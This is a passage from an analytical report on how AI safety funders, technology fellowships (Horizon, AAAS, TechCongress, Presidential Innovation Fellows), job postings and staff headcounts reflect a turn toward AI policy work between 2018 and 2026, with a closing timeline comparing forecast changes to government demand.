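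Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was not meant to advance particular policies, did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team were its consultants. He denied that money was the motive and argued that the proposed rules would burden the largest AI companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

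The denial about screening does not fit well with how the programme first advertised itself. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, that invited people who shared the foundation's concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. The foundation went further in its public calls. In 2021, the first quality it listed after the right level of seniority was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In 2022, it dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

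Zwetsloot may have accurately described Horizon's practice in late 2023, because the wording Politico found no longer appeared on the fellowship's website by then. A person can also be interested in a risk without thinking it likely. But the fellows Politico found in the Senate came from the first two cohorts, and Open Philanthropy had recruited both cohorts by asking for people who shared its priorities.

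There is much less evidence that the fellows changed what Congress did. Politico did not identify any provision a fellow had inserted or any senator a fellow had persuaded. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the fellow at the Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Some fellows worked on subjects the critics cared about. Michael Yang, from the first cohort, for example, joined a project on equity in the technology that public bodies use.

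Horizon's rule against instructing fellows addresses only part of the charge, though. A funder could still gain influence by selecting people who already worry about catastrophic risk, because it would not need to tell them what to think once they reached the Senate.

In 2025 the argument returned, this time over export controls on AI chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that one fellow had worked on the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon replied that hosts decide what fellows do and that its fellows and donors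 hold a wide range of political views. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

### What a placement reveals about government demand

The dispute matters here because it concerns who chose the fellows. A Senate office that took a fellow in 2023 wanted help with AI or biotechnology and could get it for free. It chose from people an AI safety funder had recruited and paid for, so the fellow's interest in catastrophic risk reflects the funder's preferences. The office might have been just as happy with an expert on copyright or facial recognition if someone had offered one on the same terms.

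The fellows also decide which hosts to approach. By late 2023 they would naturally have wanted to work for the senators writing AI bills, which could explain why so many were near Schumer even if the donor didn't plan it. So government attention probably influenced where fellows went, though it came too late to explain why the fellowship existed.

Congressional placements were always a minority of Horizon's total. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, out of more than 80 people placed by the end of 2025, though the count may leave out some committees. Using Horizon's total to measure government demand would still overstate it, because the total includes many people at think tanks, some of which depend on grants from the same donors.

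Whether an office keeps its fellow after the free year is better evidence, because the office then has to pay. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time, and both fellows whose export-control work the Examiner described received offers to stay in government. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, but that figure combines public employers with think tanks. The number hired with public money would be more useful, and Horizon could easily publish it.

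According to Politico, supporters and critics alike attributed the network's growth largely to Washington's shortage of staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. The critics responded by starting to build their own network, and in late September 2023 civil society groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. The critics had much less money, so an office that wanted a full-time AI adviser was more likely to get one funded by an AI safety donor.

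### Other programmes with the same backers

Horizon is the main AI safety programme that pays people to work inside the US government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and GovAI, a research centre that began in Oxford, also run fellowships, but these mainly train policy researchers. Their fellows can still go on to work in Washington, as Di Cooke did. She held a research fellowship at GovAI before joining the first Open Philanthropy cohort, with a placement at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

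RAND, a large think tank that advises the government, hosted Horizon fellows and also received money directly from Open Philanthropy. The foundation gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He was CSET's founding director before working in the Biden White House, and for a time he sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Even if that is right, one donor supported CSET, RAND and Horizon, and some of the same people moved between them, so they are not three separate signs that Washington wanted AI experts.

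Horizon has also given money to fellowships that began outside AI safety. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile of Horizon's grantmaking, lists grants of about $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

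## Technology fellowships from outside AI safety

Several fellowships that AI safety donors did not found also turned to AI, but only in 2023 and 2024, about two years or more after Open Philanthropy advertised its first policy fellowship. They are a useful comparison because their organisers had no known stake in how soon advanced AI arrives. Their turn to AI therefore suggests a cause that affected everyone, such as ChatGPT or Congress's interest in legislating.

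### Six AI fellows in two months

AAAS, the science association that sent out the urgent call for AI fellows in July 2023, has funded scientists to work in government for 50 years. In 2023 it placed more than 270 of them in Congress and federal agencies. It seldom builds a fellowship around one issue. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes how AAAS came to make an exception for AI.

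At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, asked the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, whether the coming class would deal with AI. Mundie pointed out that AAAS recruits only once a year, so if it waited for the class of September 2024, no specialists would be advising Congress while it decided how to regulate AI. Parikh agreed, and AAAS launched its Rapid Response Cohort in AI within two months. More than 130 people applied, and six started work that October in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and at the Senate Banking Committee.

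AAAS attributed the cohort to Congress's surging interest in AI after ChatGPT. The dates fit, since whatever prompted the cohort had happened by July 2023, two months after Sam Altman testified to the Senate. Mundie called the interest in AI legislation a "once in a hundred years phenomenon". By his account, his pitch was about legislation and did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive.

It is less clear that Senate offices had asked for help, since the proposal came from a former technology executive. Most of the host offices were also used to having fellows. TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, a list of that programme's placements since 2016, includes five of the six hosts, all except Kelly's office. Heinrich and Rounds already had fellows whom Open Philanthropy had funded. An office that is used to fellows can easily accept another free expert, so the cohort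 is weak evidence that demand had spread across Congress.

AAAS could move this fast because it was adding six people to a programme that already worked. Starting a new programme takes much longer. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023) recounts that Travis Moore held his first meetings about TechCongress in January 2015, expected funding by the spring, and did not raise enough until November.

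### Company money in Senate offices

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the AAAS cohort's funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals provided the rest. Mundie gave a small amount himself and had also asked friends at the companies to contribute. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before.

Tim Stretton of POGO, who had also criticised the Open Philanthropy fellowships, said people would worry if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said technology companies had long used their money to gain an unfair advantage. AAAS replied that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. An aide to Wyden said the senator set his office's policy on technology, but that offices would need fewer fellows if Congress paid for more of its own staff.

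The companies are a poor example of neutral outsiders because they had an interest in AI law. But they had that interest whatever they believed about timelines, and it gave them a reason to pay only once Congress was considering AI laws. OpenAI fits this argument less well, since its stated purpose is to build AGI and its leaders have strong views on when AGI will arrive. But it was one of five companies that together paid about a third of the cost, so its views probably mattered little.

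AAAS did not treat AI as a permanent specialism. In *Nov-Dec 2024* (2024), an AAAS newsletter for former fellows, the programme's director asked readers what the next rapid response cohort should focus on.

### TechCongress turned to AI without growing

TechCongress is a better comparison over time because it had placed technologists in Congress for years before ChatGPT. TechCongress announced that the Knight Foundation gave it $2.5 million in June 2022, partly to expand from 16 fellows a year to 24. It had therefore planned its 2023 growth before the excitement over chatbots began.

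It may not have grown at all. In TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) the organisation expected to reach its goal of 24 placements that year, and in TechCongress' *Applications are open for our January 2025 Fellowships!* (2024) it counted 16 for 2024. Its lists of names are shorter:

| Year | Fellows announced | Fellows on placement lists | Listed fellows with AI in their job description |
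|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not given | 20 | Not given |
| 2023 | 24 | 20 | 4 of 9 (June announcement only) |
| 2024 | 16 | 13 | 6 of 13 |
| 2025 | 14 | 14 | 8 of 14 |
| 2026 | 16 | 15 | Not given |

The 2024 figures come from TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2024). The 2025 figures come from the organisation's blog, where TechCongress (2026) also announced the 16 arrivals for 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists the 15 who found offices.

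TechCongress's running totals support the shorter lists. The names add up to 75 by the end of 2022, and the organisation counted 109 fellows in July 2024. That leaves 34 for 2023 and 2024 combined, six fewer than the 40 announced. Some people may have accepted a fellowship but never started in an office.

On either count, placements fell by about a third in 2024. TechCongress' *Why is There No June 2024 Cohort?* traces the decision to a staff retreat in April 2023, where the team began planning to replace two classes a year with one larger class in January. The full announcement, in TechCongress' *About TC*, says the team wanted to improve the fellowship for its participants, embrace "the critical moment created by the growth of Artificial Intelligence", test an annual cycle and make time to think about growth. Placing fewer people seems at odds with the second aim, but nothing in the explanation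 suggests that offices had lost interest. Siegel Family Endowment describes once-reluctant offices as clamouring for fellows.

The fellows' work did change. TechCongress chose its January 2023 class around the time ChatGPT came out, and only one of the ten biographies in its *Announcing Our January 2023 Fellows* mentions AI. By 2025, more than half of the fellows had AI in their job descriptions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because biographies describe past experience rather than current duties. Some earlier fellows had also worked on AI, including B Cavello, who worked on algorithmic accountability for Wyden in 2021.

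The host offices probably drove this change. Moore told Bordelon that it was "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. The programme turned such people away, but most of its fellows still worked on AI because that was the work their host offices had for them.

Congressional offices were slower to pay for the expertise themselves. In late 2023, Moore said that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. Five of the 14 fellows from 2025 moved into staff jobs, only a slightly higher share. Congress had fewer than 30 technologists on staff from autumn 2023 to summer 2024, though Moore thought it needed about 60.

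In 2026 Congress's interest in AI still exceeded its capacity to deal with it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". TechCongress had hoped to recruit 20 fellows that year. It had also opened the programme to experts in climate technology, criminal justice and space science, so it was not only responding to demand for AI expertise.

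### A fellowship for one executive order

In 2024 TechCongress ran an AI Safety Fellowship that placed technologists in federal agencies, though it normally avoids fellowships on a single technology and had never before placed anyone in the executive branch. The fellowship offered "several" experienced technologists $190,000 each to spend a year in an agency, starting in August or September. The possible hosts were the Departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security.

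TechCongress linked the fellowship's work directly to President Biden's executive order and listed tasks such as assessing AI models and helping to write safety guidance. It called the fellowship a "stopgap" that would show agencies why they should hire such people themselves, and promised not to run it again. It had used this approach before, in 2020, when it recruited fellows to help Congress work remotely during the pandemic. The House later funded its own digital service.

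Among the nonprofit-run programmes in the comparison group, this one best supports the demand explanation, because a general technology fellowship made an exception to its own rules in response to a government mandate. However, TechCongress's announcement does not name the funder, and if an AI safety donor paid, the fellowship does not belong in the comparison group.

TechCongress later renamed the AI Safety Fellowship the "AI Security Fellowship" on its website. It left the text almost unchanged, including the 2024 start dates and a mention of the old name in a paragraph on conflicts of interest, and added a notice that applications had closed. TechCongress did not explain the new name. It may have been adapting to the Trump administration, which removed "safety" from the name of the government's own AI institute in 2025.

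### Federal and university programmes

The federal Presidential Innovation Fellows program turned to AI in response to a government order. In April 2023, GSA's *New Presidential Innovation Fellows Will Design Lasting, Impactful Solutions for Government Services* announced 20 fellows, mainly to improve public services. In June 2024, GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence* announced 11 fellows at eight agencies and cited the executive order as the reason for the focus on AI. Their projects included work on access to justice and the electricity grid, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

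The AI cohort was in addition to the usual class. In March 2024, GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* had already announced 21 fellows to work on technology broadly. The White House task force on AI hiring reported 21 Innovation Fellows in AI roles by the end of that month, so it seems to have counted the whole general class. This is another reason to think the talent surge's totals are too high.

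GSA (2024) announced that the US Digital Corps took on 70 fellows in August 2024 and that more than 40 of them would work on projects related to AI. Taxpayers fund both programmes, so AI safety donors had no direct part in their growth.

Stanford University's programme is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* describes a fellowship that began in 2023 and sent 12 students to ten-week summer jobs in Washington in 2024. Because it had fellows at work in 2023, it may well have been planned before ChatGPT came out. The university explained the programme partly by a long-standing shortage, with fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs going into public service.

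### How independent the comparison group was

AI safety money reached two of these organisations through Horizon's grants to AAAS and TechCongress. Remco Zwetsloot said the $150,000 for AAAS came from "leftover general funds" and was meant to help launch the AI cohort. If each AAAS fellow cost as much as a fellow in Open Philanthropy's first round, the grant covered roughly an eighth of the cohort. The grants make the programmes less than fully independent of AI safety, but Mundie had the idea and technology companies gave more money.

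TechCongress depended even less on Horizon. The Ford Foundation approved a one-year grant of $615,000 to it in November 2023, and TechCongress does not let any funder provide more than 20% of its budget. Horizon's money therefore hardly weakens the inference from TechCongress's ordinary fellowship. It could matter a good deal for the AI Safety Fellowship, where the roughly $240,000 from Horizon would have covered one stipend and part of another.

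AAAS and TechCongress probably shared applicants with Horizon too, though none of the three publishes the overlap. All three recruited technically trained people for similar offices, and in January 2026 TechCongress and Horizon fellows toured Capitol Hill and met congressional staff together. At least two TechCongress fellows had also worked with the Georgetown think tank where Zwetsloot had the idea for Horizon. Someone who applied to all three programmes would count three times in any total of applications, so rising applications at each are not separate evidence of growing interest. The overlap weakens the evidence from the organisers' decisions much less, because AAAS and TechCongress chose to create AI fellowships before anyone could apply for them.

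None of these programmes appears to have preferred applicants who worried about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had asked its first applicants to share its longtermist priorities. TechCongress, by contrast, avoided candidates with narrow agendas and wanted its AI Safety fellows to address "present risks and potential harms". Work such as testing dangerous models would attract some people from AI safety, but this weakens the comparison only slightly.

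A larger problem is that earlier technology fellowships, including some that had nothing to do with AI safety, may have helped create the government demand that later fellowships met. Moore credits technologists in congressional offices with Congress's interest in regulating AI. Olivia Zhu, a former Presidential Innovation Fellow, worked on the executive order under which the government recruited more Innovation Fellows.

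Cohort sizes also complicate the case for demand. TechCongress shrank from 20 fellows in 2023 to 14 in 2025, while Horizon grew from 20 to 27. If Congress's demand for AI expertise had set the size of every programme, TechCongress should have grown too. The timelines explanation predicts the difference between the two programmes, since it implies that programmes grow mainly where AI safety donors pay for them. But the sizes may also reflect Horizon's millions of dollars in reserve and TechCongress's choice to run one class a year. The work that hosts chose for fellows is better evidence of what Congress wanted, and it shifted towards AI in a programme whose founder had tried to avoid specialists.

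Congress would therefore have found some AI advisers after ChatGPT even if AI safety donors had never paid for any, but there would have been fewer of them, and probably fewer who worried about catastrophe. The fellowships from outside AI safety don't explain why Open Philanthropy began recruiting such people in 2021, when AAAS and TechCongress were still running general technology and science fellowships.

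## Job postings and headcounts in AI governance

Employers advertised more AI policy jobs after the middle of 2023, and these jobs cost them money, unlike fellows provided for free. But there appears to be no published count of such jobs for 2021 or 2022, and one British employer posted more than half of the government jobs in the most complete later count. Technical safety work was growing too, so the increase in policy jobs is evidence of a turn to policy only if governance's share of the field's jobs or people also grew.

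### How a job gets onto the 80,000 Hours board

The main public record of these jobs is the 80,000 Hours job board, which is selective. 80,000 Hours regularly checks the vacancy pages of organisations it knows, and also hears about jobs from experts, its own staff and outsiders. Staff pick jobs they think could help solve one of 80,000 Hours' priority problems, or could give someone the skills and contacts to work on one later. They normally spend less than a minute on a job if they know the employer and the type of role. They look longer at less familiar jobs and sometimes ask an expert. Each job also gets one or more tags for the main skills it needs, such as research or policy.

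Staff reject far more than they list. In 2019 they reviewed about 20,000 vacancies across all subjects and posted about 1,000.

The board lists only publicly advertised jobs, so it misses hiring through private networks, which is probably common for senior posts. 80,000 Hours thinks it may also under-represent new organisations, jobs outside the US and UK, and large employers with too many vacancies to review. The US federal government is a very large employer, so the board may well undercount the demand that matters most for explaining the turn to policy in Washington.

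### What employers advertised from 2023 to 2026

80,000 Hours' job board carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to the organisation's March 2025 analysis, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. The number rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. Nonprofits usually posted the most AI roles, but companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024. US agencies were then hiring under President Biden's executive order, and Britain was staffing a new AI institute. The analysis does not give the number of government roles in each country.

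A later count, based on data from 80,000 Hours, covers 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. If both analyses defined an AI role the same way, subtracting the postings implied by the earlier monthly averages leaves roughly 115 to 125 a month from January 2025 on. The number of advertised jobs therefore seems to have kept growing while the US government cut its staff.

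Of the 3,654 postings, 890 (24.4%) had the policy tag and 1,571 (43%) had the research tag. These tags don't separate policy from technical work, because the research tag covers someone who studies export controls as well as someone who experiments on models. Both tags appeared on 414 postings, so almost half of the policy roles also called for research skills. There were 476 postings with the policy tag but not the research tag, and the reverse was true of 1,157.

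Neither analysis shows whether policy's share changed. The count to 2026 pools all three years, so it gives an average but no trend. The 2025 analysis describes a trend, but the total number of AI roles was also rising over much of the same period.

The pooled count is better for showing who wanted policy skills. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction, with the employer groups treated as separate.

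| Employer | AI postings | With the policy tag | Share with the policy tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 84 | 39% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 128 | 75% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 131 | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 51 | 22% |
| Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 645 | 90 | 14% |
| Employers not classified | 1,954 | 406 | 21% |

### One British employer

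Much of the apparent government demand on the board came from one employer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector roles, including 84 of the 212 policy roles.

The AI Security Institute grew very quickly. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its total government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million.

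The institute posted more roles in three years than it probably has staff. Some adverts may have repeated earlier ones, and others will have been for replacing people who left. A single advert can also recruit several people. The number of postings is therefore a poor guide to how many people an employer added, even when the job board covers that employer well.

Excluding the institute, the board listed 128 public-sector policy roles in three years, or about 43 a year, including jobs in the US, the European Union, Singapore, Australia and other parts of the British government. The Horizon Institute alone selected between 20 and 35 fellows a year over roughly the same period, though many of them went to think tanks. Anyone who wanted to work on AI policy inside the US government would have found few suitable openings on the board, and a fellowship would have been an obvious alternative.

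A third of the British institute's postings listed software engineering skills, compared with 12% at other public institutions, where three-quarters of postings listed policy skills. A programmer from technical safety research could join the British government and keep programming, but at most other public institutions would have had to learn policy, which the American fellowships were set up to teach.

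### Before 2023

The monthly figures begin in 2023 and the later count begins in March of that year, so neither shows whether policy jobs were increasing before ChatGPT's release, or before forecasts first moved sharply in spring 2022.

Most of the surviving evidence from 2021 and 2022 is about readers of job postings. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2022), an advert for someone to run its job board, reported that clicks through to employers' adverts rose 51% in 2021. According to a later review by 80,000 Hours, clicks in 2022 were three times the 2020 level. The growth could have come from more vacancies or from more visitors, and the organisation had increased its spending on marketing.

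The only series of job postings that goes back to 2022 does not count AI roles separately. *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board*, by a member of the group High Impact Engineers, used the board's regular update emails to track its size from May 2022 to February 2024. The board usually had between 680 and 880 open roles across all subjects and did not grow much over the period. The number of AI roles rose throughout 2023, so they probably made up a growing share of the board.

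### How the editors affect the count

The same analysis shows how easily a search by the job board's staff can be mistaken for a rise in demand from employers. In July 2023 the number of new roles in physical engineering, such as mechanical and biological engineering, rose from fewer than five a month to around ten. When the author showed 80,000 Hours a draft, the organisation explained that its staff had made a push in June and July to find technical jobs in biosecurity. Many of the employers had existed for years, but the board had not listed them.

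Policy roles began to rise at about the same time. There is no evidence of a similar push for them that summer, but 80,000 Hours warned that some of the trends might be due to it getting better at adding jobs over the years.

80,000 Hours planned to look for more governance jobs, and said in its comments on *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs* that it expected to list more roles in technical AI governance, such as work on controlling access to computing power. The data in that analysis end in February 2024, so it probably made this plan some months before August 2024, when it moved governance above technical research in its career ranking. It gave the growth in governance jobs as one reason for the change, but did not say what evidence of growth it had used. If staff relied partly on their own job board, their interest in governance helped to produce the increase they used to justify the new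 ranking.

The 80,000 Hours job board is not independent evidence that employers wanted more policy staff, because 80,000 Hours also decided which careers mattered, searched for jobs in them and counted what it found. The jobs themselves were real, including those at the British institute.

In July 2026, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. It would keep entry-level and junior jobs in those areas because they could teach skills that people might later use on AI. The manager explained that AI models had improved faster than expected that year, and that transformative AI now seemed quite likely by 2040 and quite plausible within five years.

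The manager considered the objection that work in other areas was still more tractable, but judged that AI's urgency outweighed it. Losing readers also did not seem a great risk, because about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI since the organisation's turn towards AGI in 2025.

The new rule came four months after the count of 3,654 postings ended, so it cannot have affected those figures. In later counts, it will raise AI's share of the board even if employers advertise the same jobs as before. The rule does not favour policy over technical research, so a comparison between those two would still be informative.

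### Vacancies outside the board

General statistics on AI vacancies do not depend on the editors' judgement, but they usually combine governance jobs with other AI jobs. For example, Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) counts any posting that lists an AI-related skill, from machine learning to AI ethics and governance.

These statistics help test whether the 80,000 Hours board simply followed the wider market. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025) found that the share of US postings requiring AI skills fell from 1.6% in 2022 to 1.3% in 2023, then rose to 1.7% in 2024. AI roles on the board rose throughout 2023, so they did not follow the wider market's decline. But Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, dates the wider market's recovery to mid-2023, when employers began to want people who could work with generative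 AI. Demand for policy skills on the board also increased after mid-2023, and ChatGPT could have contributed to both increases.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) used a narrower measure that is closer to governance. It searched AI-related job adverts in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average, the share of adverts using these terms rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, with faster growth from 2024. The US share was 1% in March 2025. Unlike the counts from the 80,000 Hours board, these figures show a rise in share among employers with no connection to AI safety.

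In the US, the terms were most common in adverts for legal jobs (3.5% of those that mentioned AI), followed by banking and research. Checking a bank's lending software for bias is AI governance in a broad sense, but people who worry about AI takeover are unlikely to see such a job as a way to prevent it. Hiring Lab found no correlation between the strength of a country's AI regulation and its share of adverts using the terms, and suggested that companies' concern for their reputation might matter more.

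Only the figures on federal job listings cover both the US government and the years before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 184 technical listings that named AI skills in 2021 and 318 in 2024, or about 8% of all technical listings in 2024. The government was therefore already advertising for AI skills at more than half the 2024 rate in 2021. From the start of 2025 to the report's publication in April 2026, it posted only 160 full-time roles that require AI expertise, or about ten a month, compared with 15 a month in 2021 and 26 or 27 in 2024.

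These were jobs for people with technical skills, and many involved building or running AI systems for agencies. The postings support the view that federal demand for AI skills existed before the excitement over chatbots, rose with it and then fell. They do not show how many agencies wanted someone to write AI policy. In three years, 80,000 Hours listed 171 roles at public institutions worldwide, excluding the British institute, barely half the number of AI listings the US government posted in 2024 alone. Its editors evidently either thought that few of the federal jobs bore on catastrophic risk or lacked the time to go through them.

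### Whether governance outgrew technical work

Headcounts are a better measure of policy's share of the field than job adverts. The fullest count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists AI safety organisations and estimates each one's full-time staff. The same author had estimated in 2022 that about 300 people did technical work and 100 did non-technical work, which is mostly governance, policy and advocacy. The 2025 estimates are about 600 and 500, which would mean that technical staff doubled, non-technical staff grew fivefold, and the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%.

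Much of this apparent turn to policy comes from better counting. The 2025 list includes twelve non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022 but that the earlier estimate did not name. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on the present effects of AI on society. The twelve have 123 staff in total on the 2025 list, more than the earlier estimate gave for the whole non-technical field in 2022.

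Two ways of reducing this problem give different answers. The first compares only the groups that appear in both counts. The second removes every organisation founded after 2022 from the 2025 list and compares the resulting share with that of the full list. The last row of the table reclassifies three model-testing teams as non-technical.

| Method | Non-technical share, 2022 | Non-technical share, 2025 |
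|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 25% | 45% |
| Only groups named in both counts | 28% | 42–45% |
| 2025 list, by founding date | 42% | 44% |
| 2025 list, with model testing counted as governance | 42% | 53% |

Among groups in both counts, non-technical staff more than doubled, from 76 to 166, while technical staff rose from about 195 to between 203 and 233 (the 2025 list includes one technical group twice, with different staff numbers). But the counting rules seem to have changed between the two counts. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, went from 4 people to 25, and a staff member commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a technical group, went from 25 people to 10, which seems to reflect a new definition more than a loss of staff.

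The method based on founding dates avoids that problem but assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. It therefore misses growth at organisations such as GovAI, which had an estimated 10 people in 2022 and 40 in 2025. It does show that the mix of new organisations did not shift towards policy. Of the 70 technical organisations on the list, 30 (about 43%) date from 2023 or later, as do 20 of the 45 non-technical ones (about 44%).

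The non-technical share probably rose, but by less than the published totals suggest, and mostly because existing organisations expanded. A slightly revised version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts growth at about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. It also reports that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. Some of them may only have added a fashionable label to work they were already doing.

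All these estimates are rough. The author used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then judged staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader objected that the list missed academics and Chinese institutes, and another was surprised by the low figures for safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the companies' technical teams are much larger than the author estimated, the non-technical share in 2025 was below 44%.

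The bigger uncertainty is how to classify model testing. The list counts METR, Apollo Research and the testing staff of the UK AI Security Institute as technical. All three date from 2023, and together they have 100 people. Their work could equally be classed as technical AI governance. If they are counted as governance staff, the non-technical share has risen by eleven points since 2022 instead of two. Much of the turn to policy would then consist of technical people doing technical work for a new purpose.

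Governments created many of the new jobs. The list includes 195 staff at non-technical organisations founded since the start of 2023. Of these, 50 work at the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, and 25 work at the British institute. The US government's centre for testing AI has 10.

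## Which change came first

The table below lists the main changes in order of the latest date when each was probably decided. For fellowships and vacancies, the estimates allow for lead time.

| Probably decided | Visible | What changed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2018 | September 2018 | 80,000 Hours ranks policy first | Advice |
| By March 2021 | March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI calls for more technical staff | Government |
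| 2019 to mid-2021 | July 2021 | Open Philanthropy advertises its first policy fellowship | Fellowships |
| By March 2022 | March 2022 | 80,000 Hours puts technical research first | Advice |
| April to May 2022 | At once | Metaculus forecasts drop sharply | Forecasts |
| By mid-2022 | August 2022 | Open Philanthropy repeats its fellowship | Fellowships |
| Late 2020 to mid-2022 | August 2022 | Ajeya Cotra's median moves from 2050 to 2040 | Forecasts |
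| By October 2022 | October 2022 | Commerce Department restricts AI chip exports | Government |
| Before December 2022 | End of 2022 | Good Ventures gives Horizon $11.8 million | Fellowships |
| December 2022 to April 2023 | At once | Metaculus forecasts shorten after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Forecasts |
| By May 2023 | May 2023 | Senate hearing with Sam Altman | Government |
| Spring or summer 2023 | After mid-2023 | Employers advertise more policy jobs | Job postings |
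| July 2023 | October 2023 | AAAS places six AI fellows | Fellowships |
| By October 2023 | October 2023 | Executive order starts the federal hiring surge | Government |
| After October 2023 | 2024 | TechCongress and the Presidential Innovation Fellows create AI cohorts | Fellowships |
| Mid-2024 or a little earlier | August 2024 | 80,000 Hours ranks policy first again | Advice |
| By January 2025 | January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order and freezes hiring | Government |
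| Early 2025 | Spring 2025 | 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI | Advice |
| Second half of 2025 | January 2026 | Horizon's cohort grows from 27 to 35 | Fellowships |
| November 2026 | At once | Forecasts shorten again | Forecasts |

### Starts and growth

The turn to policy started before the published forecasts changed. 80,000 Hours ranked policy first in 2018, and Open Philanthropy had settled on its fellowship by July 2021, nine months before the Metaculus forecasts fell. The commission's report, published four months before the fellowship, is the only earlier government event in the table, and it cannot have inspired the idea, which Remco Zwetsloot traces to 2019. This order of events makes it less likely that a forecast update triggered the turn, and it only weakly supports the demand explanation.

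The growth came later. AAAS, TechCongress and the Presidential Innovation Fellows created their AI cohorts after ChatGPT's release and after Congress or the White House had taken an interest. Policy vacancies increased at about the same time. Horizon, by contrast, grew by a few fellows a year both before and after these events.

80,000 Hours ranked policy first again sixteen months after the burst of forecast updates ended and ten months after the executive order. Rankings can be changed very quickly, so neither event looks like a direct trigger.

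### The case for timelines

Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Cotra's 2020 estimate for the same date was about 15%. Open Philanthropy therefore had a reason to train policy advisers from 2016 onwards. Because the estimate had barely changed by 2020, it does not explain why the foundation waited until 2021.

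Some people at the foundation may have expected faster progress than its published figures implied. Berger (2024), its chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that some colleagues had already assumed a high probability of breakthroughs like those of the previous two years. The career of his predecessor, Holden Karnofsky, also fits this account. Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 to work on safety standards that could stop companies deploying dangerous AI, and Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the leadership had been preparing for that step for over a year. Karnofsky was therefore considering a move before ChatGPT came out, although Berger does not say that shorter timelines were the reason.

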